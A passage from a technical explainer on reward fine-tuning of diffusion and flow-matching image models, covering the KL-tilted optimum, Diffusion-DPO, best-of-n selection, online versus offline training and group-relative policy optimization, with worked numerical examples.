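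(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. The last column sums to 1.01 because of rounding.)

At $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.90, $0.09\times 2.718 = 0.245$ and $0.01 \times 7.389 = 0.074$. Dividing each product by their total, 1.219, gives the column in the table. At $\beta = 0.25$, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the rarest picture becomes the most common.

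Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on C, for an average reward of 2. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse is a property of the objective and would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output. (A later section covers how much variety real image models lose.) With the penalty, producing only C gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.01) = 4.61$ nats. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty is therefore 1.15, which leaves $2 - 1.15 = 0.85$, slightly less than the tilted distribution's 0.89.

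Ties are common with verifiable rewards. If the prompt asks for four cups, every picture in which the detector finds four cups may earn the full reward. Under pure reward maximization, a model that only produces copies of one such picture then scores as well as one that keeps all the variety the base model had. Dymetman shows that a small penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

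A picture with zero base probability stays at zero, because no finite multiplier can change that, but a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives every picture at least a tiny probability density, so it rules none out. If the base model produces a correct picture once in a million attempts, and that picture's reward is one point above all others, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the multiplier is 485 million and the picture has 99.8% of the probability at the optimum. But DDPO's batches of 256 pictures would contain it only about once in 3,900 iterations, so training may never reach that optimum. Black and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the dolphin on a bike.

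### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues observe that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating starts from a *prior*, a probability for each possibility before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each of these by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the base model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

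To make this literal, they introduce a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}$, for "optimality", and set the probability that it is yes for a given output $x$ to $e^{r(x)}$, with rewards of zero or below. The tilted distribution is then the distribution of outputs given that $\mathcal{O}$ is yes.

The ideal output of reward training can be obtained without any training, by drawing enough pictures from the base model and randomly discarding some with probabilities that depend on their reward. In the three-picture example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. At $\beta=1$, picture A is then kept with probability 0.14, B with probability 0.37, and C always. About one in six of the pictures drawn is kept, and those kept are 74% A, 20% B and 6% C. At $\beta=0.25$, only about one in 84 is kept.

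The Bayesian reading appeals to Korbak and colleagues mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it. Filtering is one method, and adjusting the weights is another. Faster ways of sampling from the tilt without training can be much less accurate. A common one estimates the finished picture at each denoising step and steers by the gradient of the reward at that estimate. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculated the result for normal distributions. If the base distribution has variance 1 and the reward is minus the squared distance to a target, the exact tilt at $\beta=1$ moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and leaves a variance of 0.33. Steering by a single random estimate moves the mean 8% past the target and leaves a variance of 0.14. The quadratic reward has no flaw to exploit,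 so the approximation alone causes the overshoot.

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reward maximization degenerates without a penalty. Some methods that match a target distribution but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning do about as well on language models as penalized training. They conclude that penalized training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

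I don't think the algebra can carry that much weight.

The two descriptions of penalized training differ only by a constant, so the training's success doesn't support one over the other. The evidence is also partly stipulated, since no one observes that a picture is "optimal", and trainers usually pick $\beta$ because it gives good pictures, not because it measures how reliable the reward is.

### Where training departs from the formula

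In practice, training stops early, which can have a similar effect to a KL penalty. Each perfect round of reward-weighted regression applies the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the total multiplier is $e^{nr/\beta}$, which gives the tilted distribution with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$. The effective penalty therefore weakens with each round, and the distribution collapses if training continues indefinitely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about language models, reports that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen divergence.

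Clipping has a similar limitation. It limits how far each update moves the generator from its latest version, not from the base model, so over many batches the generator can drift any distance from the base model. DDPO clips but has no penalty, so only a collapsed generator maximizes its objective, and its users rely on stopping training before the generator collapses.

Even penalized runs can end far from their optimum. Fan and colleagues clearly raised the final reward in one DPOK run by adding a learned baseline. Since a baseline does not change the objective, the run without it had almost certainly stopped well short of the optimum.

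A network also can't represent every distribution. By the rearranged objective above, the best it can do is minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$, which penalizes a model only lightly for omitting part of the target. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One model is correct 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the network can represent only these two, the repetitive one scores better on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.06. Lowering $\beta$ to get more correct outputs can therefore cause a collapse that the ideal formula doesn't predict.

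In a simple enough case, training does produce the distribution that the formula predicts. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, trained a flow-matching model that generates single numbers instead of images. The base distribution has 70% of its probability in a hump around −2.5 and 30% in one around 2.5. With a reward of $0.1x$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the formula predicts that the right-hand hump will grow to about 70%, and they report that the samples closely match the prediction.

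They also show that users can change the strength of the tilt after training. At each step the sampler adds $w$ times the tuned model's velocity to $1-w$ times the base model's. If the tuned model has reached its optimum, the corresponding mixture of final distributions is

$$p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-w}\,(p^*)^{w} \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}\,e^{w r/\beta}$$

which is the tilted distribution for $\beta/w$. In the three-picture example, $w=4$ would turn the $\beta=1$ column into the $\beta=0.25$ column. For real image models this is an approximation, because blending velocities at the noisy steps doesn't exactly produce that mixture at the end.

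### The starting noise

DPOK penalizes the denoising steps instead of the finished pictures. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that this substitution can change the optimum. Training alters the denoising steps but not the distribution of the starting noise $x_T$. The best the generator can do is to tilt the pictures reachable from each starting point separately:

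$$p^*(x\mid x_T) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid x_T)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z(x_T)}$$

Each starting point now has its own total $Z(x_T)$. A starting point that leads to high-scoring pictures has a large total, and dividing by it cancels part of the increase in those pictures' probability.

Return to the three pictures, and suppose that 90% of starting points always lead to A. The other 10% lead to B nine times in ten and to C otherwise. The base frequencies are the same as before. At $\beta=1$, training can shift probability from B to C but can take none from A:

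| | Base model | Tilted, $\beta = 1$ | Trajectory penalty, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Picture B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.077 |
| Picture C | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.023 |

A stays at 0.90 no matter how small $\beta$ becomes. In the extreme case, the sampler adds no noise, so each starting point leads to exactly one picture. The multiplier and the total then cancel, and the ideal result of penalized training is the unchanged base model.

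The remedy is to make the sampler forget where it started. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add a large amount of noise early in sampling and correct the velocity to compensate, so that the base model's distribution at every moment stays the same. For the straight-line flow-matching model described earlier, with pure noise at $t=1$ and the picture at $t=0$, the required noise level is

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

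The noise added during sampling is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this schedule *memoryless* because the finished picture is statistically independent of the starting noise. Every starting point then has the same total $Z$, and the optimum is the tilted distribution again. The added noise is necessary only during fine-tuning, and users can go back to an ordinary noiseless sampler afterwards. Within the family of samplers they study, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that memoryless is the only fine-tuning schedule that lets users switch to any other schedule afterwards.

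Ho and colleagues' original diffusion sampler already has the memoryless property when its steps are small, so the bias mostly affects later, faster samplers that use little or no noise. Adjoint Matching is a training method for the corrected problem. It computes the gradient of the reward at the finished picture, carries it backward through the base model's steps, and fits the change in velocity to the result by least squares. The reward must therefore have a gradient, so file size can't be used. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) varies the penalty over time because samplers settle the outline of a picture before its details, whereas the original method penalizes a change equally at every step.

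### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a nonnegative reward $R(x)$. With the rewards 0, 1 and 2 from the example, A would never appear, B would appear a third of the time and C two thirds, whatever their base frequencies. This training target preserves some variety without a penalty.

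Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*, applied this to Stable Diffusion v1.5. Alongside the generator they train a second network $F$, which assigns an amount of "flow" to each noisy picture. Training pushes the two toward the balance

$$F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad F(x_0)=R(x_0)$$

where $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise to a picture. The left side is the flow from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. The right side is the part of the flow at $x_{t-1}$ that should have come from $x_t$. If the two agree at every step, finished pictures appear in proportion to $R$.

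As written, this target does not depend on the base model. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and if each received even a tiny reward, together they could have more probability than all the recognizable pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,R(x)$ in practice, which they can do by replacing $q$ with the base model's denoising step. If $R$ is $e^{r/\beta}$, this is the tilted distribution again, so the main contrast is between this target and unpenalized reward maximization.

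Their experiments make that comparison, with DDPO on five rewards. For each of the two versions of their method, they used the earliest checkpoint that beat DDPO's final reward. With ImageReward, the better version reached an average reward of 0.51 against DDPO's 0.29, and a diversity score of 44.9 against 26.0. With HPSv2, however, the same version was less diverse than DDPO, scoring 18.0 against 19.5. The diversity score is a rough measure because it is the FID between two batches from the same model, which would approach zero for any model if the batches were large enough. DDPO also has no KL penalty, so the results don't show whether proportional sampling beats penalized training.

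*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reaches a proportional target, but does so by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Like Korbak and colleagues, the paper concludes that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

### Reweighting and goals

Given a base model, a reward and a value of $\beta$, the tilted formula determines exactly how often each picture should appear. Describing reward tuning as a change in the mix of pictures doesn't rule out that the generator has goals, because any agent's behavior is also a distribution over outputs. For example, a courier who plans each trip to save time takes the various routes with certain frequencies, and paying her for speed changes those frequencies. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same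 tilted formula for whole sequences of an agent's states and actions. Control as inference, the framework behind the Bayesian reading, began as a formal account of how agents make decisions.

In fact the formula fits every possible outcome of fine-tuning. Take any tuned generator $p_\theta$ that produces only pictures the base model could also produce, and define a reward after the fact:

$$r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

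With this reward, $p_\theta$ is exactly the tilted distribution. (The preference losses in the next section use the same inversion.) The formula would hold whether the generator searched internally for high-scoring pictures or had only absorbed a new style, so the fact that it only reweights the base model is no evidence against goal-directedness.

The filter from the three-picture example and a perfectly trained network produce A, B and C in the same proportions, but the filter evaluates candidates as it runs and the network may not. Telling such systems apart requires evidence about how they produce their pictures, or about what they do when the consequences change.

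## How strongly do offline preference training and online reinforcement learning optimize?

The tilted formula gives the distribution that perfect training would reach. Real runs end at very different distances from the base model, partly because their training pictures come from different sources. *Offline* training learns from a fixed set of pictures collected beforehand, while *online* training, such as DDPO, scores pictures the current generator has just made.

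Three quantities describe how strongly a training run has optimized: the KL divergence of the trained generator from the base model, the gain in average reward, and the number of new pictures scored during training. The last is zero for purely offline training and was 20,000 for each of DPOK's single-prompt models.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimize for a reward, which needs no training, is to generate $n$ pictures with the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. The strength of this optimization is easy to calculate, so it is a good baseline for comparing the other methods.

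Give each picture a percentile $u$, the share of the base model's pictures that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of $n$ draws has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, most of it near 1. The divergence from the base model is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 3.17 nats for $n=64$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expression is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as always exact. The bound is nearly exact when the model almost never produces the same output twice, but can be far off otherwise. For example, this method can move a model with two equally likely outputs by at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is. The paper also shows that the best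 of $n$ beats an ordinary draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n=4$ and 98.5% for $n=64$.

The three-picture example from the previous section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, gives these results:

| | Base model | Best of 4 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| Picture B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Picture C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Average reward | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.47 |
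| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 2.75 |
| Upper bound (nats) | 0 | 0.64 | 3.17 |

Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 60,000 pictures. The conversion is only rough for trained image models, because the per-step sum that DPOK and Flow-GRPO use can overstate the divergence and therefore the equivalent $n$.

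The win rate of $n/(n+1)$ is also based on the scorer's ratings, and people agree with those ratings less often, as the PickScore experiment showed. The yardstick measures only how far the outputs have shifted, regardless of the mechanism.

### Training on pairs instead of scores

The best-known offline method is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adapts *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had developed for language models earlier that year. The data consist of prompts, each with a preferred picture $x^w$ and a rejected picture $x^l$.

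Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, set out the derivation. It starts from the tilted formula solved for the reward, $r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \beta\ln Z$. The predicted choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both pictures answer the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z$ cancels. Putting the generator being trained in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

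$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^w)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^l)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta\ln(p_\theta/p_{\text{base}})$ is the *implicit reward*. DPO fits it to people's choices in the same way that PickScore was fitted, but the score comes from the generator's own probabilities, so no separate reward model is necessary. The generator also doesn't have to produce any pictures during training.

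Since $p_\theta(x)$ is intractable for a diffusion model, Wallace and colleagues replace it with the probability of the whole route from noise to picture, whose logarithm is a sum over the $T$ denoising steps. The dataset contains only finished pictures, and the generator's own distribution over routes to a given picture is also intractable. They therefore use routes from the noising process instead, which they can produce just by adding noise to the picture.

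The function $-\ln\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The training program can therefore evaluate the loss at one random step, multiply that step's term by $T$, and obtain on average an upper bound. Each step is Gaussian, so its log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared noise-prediction errors. Write $e_\theta$ for the error of the generator being trained and $e_{\text{base}}$ for the error of the base model on the same noisy picture. The result is

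$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{base}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{base}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $\omega$ is a weight on the noise level, usually constant. Since the derivation swaps in the noising process as well as applying Jensen's inequality, the formula approximates a bound and isn't strictly one. For flow-matching models, as *ColorFLUX* (2026) explains, the same loss works with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

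*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) argues that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes the divergence from the ideal distribution to the generator. Penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which increases little when the generator omits parts of the ideal distribution. If the argument holds in practice, Diffusion-DPO should be less likely to collapse onto a few pictures. The proof assumes many samples per prompt, all drawn from the base model, but most preference datasets contain pairs from a mixture of sources.

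### What the loss does to one pair

Suppose the base model's error is 1.00 on both noisy pictures and $\beta T \omega$ is 5. Here are two possible results of training on the pair:

| | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | Implicit reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Result 2 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.31 |

In result 1, the network denoises the preferred picture better than before and the rejected one worse, as the trainers intend. According to *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), this bends denoising paths during sampling toward images like the preferred picture and away from images like the rejected one.

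Result 2 has the same loss, although the network has become worse at denoising both pictures, because the loss depends only on the gap. This happens in practice with language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to push the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers toward zero. The loss doesn't determine which outputs gain that probability, and they may be ones that no one has judged.

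Another problem is that when a pair has only one recorded choice, as is common, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. If many people had judged this pair and 73% had chosen the first picture, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 1. The gradient does shrink as the gap grows. It is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which falls from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. But a large network that trains on the same pairs for long enough can keep widening the gap on each of them. A higher $\beta$ slows the drift in probability but sets no limit on it.

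### What fresh pictures add

Suppose the trainers draw 24 pictures for a prompt, keep the best, and train the generator to imitate the pictures they keep. If the 24 always come from the base model, a generator that imitates perfectly will match best-of-24 selection, which has a KL divergence of at most 2.22 nats from the base model. Further training adds nothing beyond that.

If the trainers instead draw from the improved generator, the second round selects the best of 24 pictures that are each already the best of 24, which is the best of 576. After five rounds of perfect imitation, each picture is the best of about 8 million and the limit on the divergence has risen to 14.9 nats, although the trainers still score only 24 pictures per round for each one they keep. Real imitation is far from perfect, so these numbers are upper limits, but they show why repeated sampling can optimize so much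 harder than one pass over base-model pictures.

Mistakes in the reward compound in the same way. A reward model might give a very high score to an odd texture that appears in one of every 10,000 base-model pictures. A fixed dataset of 5,000 pairs would contain about one example. If people labeled the pairs, someone probably marked that picture as the worse one. If the reward model labeled them, the error would enter the data, but only in that one picture. An online run that scores 1,000 pictures per round would at first produce the texture about once every ten rounds, but each time it appeared, the update would make it more likely. After its frequency had doubled ten times, about one picture in ten would have it.

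However, fresh sampling also corrects errors. When an online run drifts toward blurry pictures, a reward model that penalizes blur gives the next batch low scores, and the update reverses the drift. Offline training can also change the generator's behavior on pictures outside the dataset, but its loss doesn't measure that change, so training gets no signal to correct it.

### Between offline and online

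Trainers can also repeat DPO in rounds, as Shekhar and colleagues do. After each round, the updated generator makes new pictures, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become new pairs. Shekhar and colleagues also describe two variants of the loss that apply preferences at every denoising step. D3PO assumes that each step toward the preferred picture was better than the matching step toward the other one, while SPO avoids this assumption by using a reward model that can score partly denoised pictures.

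DiffusionNFT mixes online sampling with an ordinary imitation loss. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, then convert each picture's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the average of its prompt. The program adds noise to the finished picture and minimizes

$$r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

where $v$ is the usual flow-matching target, $v^+ = (1-g)\,v_{\text{old}} + g\,v_\theta$ and $v^- = (1+g)\,v_{\text{old}} - g\,v_\theta$. Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity of the generator that made the pictures and $g$ is a setting for the size of the change. (Zheng and colleagues write it as β, but it is not the KL coefficient.)

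The formula looks odd until one solves it for a single picture. The minimum is at

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{g}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

With $g=1$, a picture with $r=0.9$ moves the velocity 80% of the way toward that picture. An average picture has no effect, and one with $r=0.1$ moves the velocity just as far in the opposite direction. Setting $g=0.1$ makes every change ten times larger. The method doesn't need step probabilities or stored routes, and the pictures can come from any sampler.

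Zheng and colleagues report that their method raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The starting score of 0.24 makes the gain look a little larger than it is, because it was measured without classifier-free guidance. With the usual guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad pictures from the training objective, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

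In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues vary how close training is to fully online. After every iteration, they set the image generator's weights to a mix of its old weights, with share $\eta$, and the newly trained ones, with share $1-\eta$. At $\eta=0$, the images always come from the latest model, and rewards rise fastest at first, but training becomes unstable and can collapse. At $\eta=0.9$, training is stable but slow. They start with a low $\eta$ and raise it as training goes on.

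*Reward backpropagation* gets much more information from each picture than the methods so far, which receive a single number per picture. If the reward is a differentiable network, the program can compute how the score would change with every pixel, then carry that gradient back through the denoising steps to the weights. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three color channels, the reward's gradient has 786,432 components. Xu and colleagues' ReFL and Clark and colleagues' DRaFT, both from 2023, use this approach.

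Zheng and colleagues call the approach highly effective but note two limits. It can't use rewards without a gradient, such as an object count, and in practice it can tune only the last, low-noise steps, because carrying a gradient through a long chain takes a lot of memory and the gradient can explode. If every step enlarged the gradient by 20%, 50 steps would make it about 9,100 times as large. The method is online in that it trains on the generator's current pictures. It optimizes the reward more strongly per picture than any policy gradient does, because it follows the reward model's exact gradient. Researchers use the same kind of gradient to construct images that fool a classifier.

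### Head-to-head comparisons

The most direct comparison is in an appendix to Flow-GRPO, an online policy-gradient method for flow-matching models. Liu and colleagues ran it against three alternatives on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, once with PickScore as the reward and once with GenEval. All the methods generated groups of the same size, 24 pictures in their main settings, and differed in what they did with them:

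| Method | Update from each group |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate the picture with the highest reward |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate all pictures, with higher rewards counting for more |
| DPO | Prefer the highest-scoring picture to the lowest-scoring one |
| Flow-GRPO | Policy gradient with advantages relative to the group |

Each alternative had an offline version, which always sampled images from the frozen base model, and an online version, which replaced the sampling model with the current one every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO reached the highest rewards on both tasks, followed by online DPO, which beat offline DPO. Supervised fine-tuning improved over time, but reward-weighted regression did not, consistent with its weak results against DDPO in 2023. Liu and colleagues plot these results but don't give final scores in the text.

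Comparing the two versions of DPO is most informative, because they share a loss, a reward and a group size and differ only in the source of the pictures. The offline version keeps generating new pictures from the base model and uses the reward model to judge them, whereas Diffusion-DPO usually trains on a fixed set of human choices. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of sampling from the current model, but doesn't show how training on a human-labeled dataset would compare.

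Flow-GRPO's lead over online DPO is harder to interpret, since the two differ in both the loss and the way they estimate a picture's likelihood. Choi and colleagues compared likelihood estimates and found that final GenEval scores all fell between 0.90 and 0.96, whatever the loss, estimate and sampler, but training speed differed far more. Training that estimated likelihood from the finished picture reached 0.95 about 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO when the sampler added noise, and 4.68 times as fast when it didn't. A noise-free sampler needs only 10 steps, compared with about 40 for the noisy one, but it can't be used with step probabilities. Most of the speedup thus came from generating pictures in fewer steps, which was possible because likelihood was estimated from the finished picture.

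Diffusion-DPO uses the same kind of finished-picture estimate, so a weak likelihood estimate can't, in general, be what limits offline preference training. Choi and colleagues tested only online methods, so their study explains differences among those methods but provides no evidence on offline training.

Claims about speed also need some caution. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT is 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, depending on the task. Choi and colleagues report that on GenEval their method is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO but only twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. This implies that DiffusionNFT is about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, which is below the range Zheng and colleagues report.

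### Is offline training safer?

Offline training isn't inherently safer than online training, even though it can't search for high-scoring pictures. In the ideal case, with enough varied pairs that follow the preference formula and a perfect fit, DPO ends at the same tilted distribution as penalized reinforcement learning with the same reward and $\beta$. In the three-picture example, an offline run at $\beta = 0.25$ would end 3.7 nats from the base model, while an online run at $\beta = 1$ would end only 0.12 nats from it.

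Shekhar and colleagues write that the DPO methods Diffusion-DPO, D3PO and SPO are all "highly susceptible to overfitting and reward hacking" in prolonged training, and they show distorted pictures from such a run. They found that the KL penalty reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Because they trained in repeated rounds, with a reward model ranking fresh pictures, their results are better evidence about preference losses than about fixed data. For fixed data, the case for expecting these problems rests more on the loss itself, which rewards unlimited confidence about each pair and doesn't control where the lost probability goes.

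They trace the failure to a base model that already lacks variety, and add a bonus for more varied outputs. The bonus is equivalent to replacing $p_{\text{base}}$ in the penalty with a flatter distribution, $p_{\text{base}}^{1/(1+\gamma)}$ rescaled to sum to one, and multiplying $\beta$ by $1+\gamma$. The penalty for departing from the reference is then stronger, but the reference is more varied. With $\gamma=1$, base frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

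Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the penalty matters. In online DPO, very small values of $\beta$ could make training collapse. They also ran Flow-GRPO, another online method, with and without the penalty, using the GenEval reward. Both runs reached 0.95, but only the one without the penalty badly damaged the pictures. On DeQA, a measure of visible distortion, the base model scores 4.07, the run with the penalty scored 4.01, and the run without it scored 2.77.

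## How does group-relative policy optimization work on image models?

Flow-GRPO, which led Liu and colleagues' comparisons in the previous section, is named after *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), researchers have extended the image version to video, speech and 3D objects since mid-2025.

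### Comparing pictures made for the same prompt

A policy gradient needs a standard for what counts as a good picture. Black and colleagues used a running mean of the rewards for each prompt, which works when the same few hundred prompts keep coming back. Another option is a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO does without both. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ pictures, the reward function scores them, and the advantage of picture $i$ is its reward measured against the group:

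$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every denoising step of picture $i$ gets this same advantage. Liu and colleagues then use DDPO's clipped update, subtract a KL penalty at each step, and average the result over the steps of each picture, the pictures in each group and the prompts.

Suppose a group of four pictures receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the steps that led to the first two pictures more probable and the steps that led to the other two less probable.

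The training program makes all of these comparisons. The network receives neither the rewards nor the other pictures in the group as input.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the generator succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Training then follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$. One percentage point of improvement counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% or 95% as it does at 50%. Rare successes therefore get a large weight. If only one of 24 pictures succeeds, its advantage is +4.80, and each of the 23 failures has an advantage of −0.21.

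The rewards within a group must vary, though. If they are all equal, the prompt contributes only its KL penalty, so GRPO has the same trouble that DDPO has with the prompt of a dolphin on a bike. If a generator succeeds 5% of the time, 71% of its groups of 24 images will contain at least one success.

### When the scores barely differ

Now suppose the four rewards are 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70. The mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. A gap of 0.01, which may just be noise in the reward model, moves the weights as strongly as the gap between complete success and failure.

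This also weakens the KL penalty, because scaling the rewards up has the same effect as scaling $\beta$ down. GRPO multiplies the rewards by 2 in the first group and by 200 in the second. With $\beta = 0.04$, which Liu and colleagues use for counting and text, the effective $\beta$ on the original reward scale is 0.02 for the first group and 0.0002 for the second.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an *illusory advantage* and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO training. Reward models such as HPSv2 often give nearly identical scores to images made for the same prompt, so the problem is common. They argue that limiting the size of the advantages would make the updates smaller but would not make their direction more reliable.

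Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model looks at every pair of pictures in the group and picks the better one. The reward is the picture's win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\text{picture } i \text{ beats picture } j]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the judge ranks four pictures consistently from best to worst, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Standardizing these as before gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

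This remedy is limited because any consistent ranking of four pictures produces those same four numbers, however alike the pictures are, so small differences still get full-sized updates. The change helps only if the judge's choice between two similar pictures is more reliable than a gap of 0.01 between their scores. Wang and colleagues think it is, because people also find it easier to compare pictures than to grade them on a fixed scale.

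They tested the idea on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, with 5,000 training prompts and groups of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in computing the training rewards, then checked the pictures for 600 other prompts against explicit requirements. (This benchmark, UniGenBench, is the team's own.)

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | Overall | Text | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 32.18 | 30.91 |
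| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 31.32 | 28.18 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 33.07 | 31.01 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 34.44 | 32.05 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.46 | 47.13 | 44.09 |

Training on HPSv2 made the pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Training on win rates avoided both problems and gave the highest scores on three quality measures that no run had used as a reward. But the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from the three scorers, so some of the gain may come from a better judge. Pairwise judging also takes more compute, because a group of 8 images has 28 pairs and a group of 24 has 276.

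### Turning a fixed path into random steps

GRPO needs a policy that can take different actions in the same state, which an ordinary flow-matching model lacks. Different starting noises still give different rewards, but the starting noise drops out of the policy gradient, and each later step has just one possible outcome. The trainers have no record of alternatives that the generator could have taken and no simple step probability to raise. (A deterministic flow does have a probability density for its finished pictures, but computing it requires the divergence of the velocity field along the path, which is expensive.)

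Liu and colleagues add noise at every step. Noise alone would spread the half-noisy pictures out and spoil the result, so they also correct the velocity. The correction follows from how noise changes a probability density $p$. Noise of strength $\sigma$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2 p = \nabla\cdot\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p\,\nabla\log p\Big)$$

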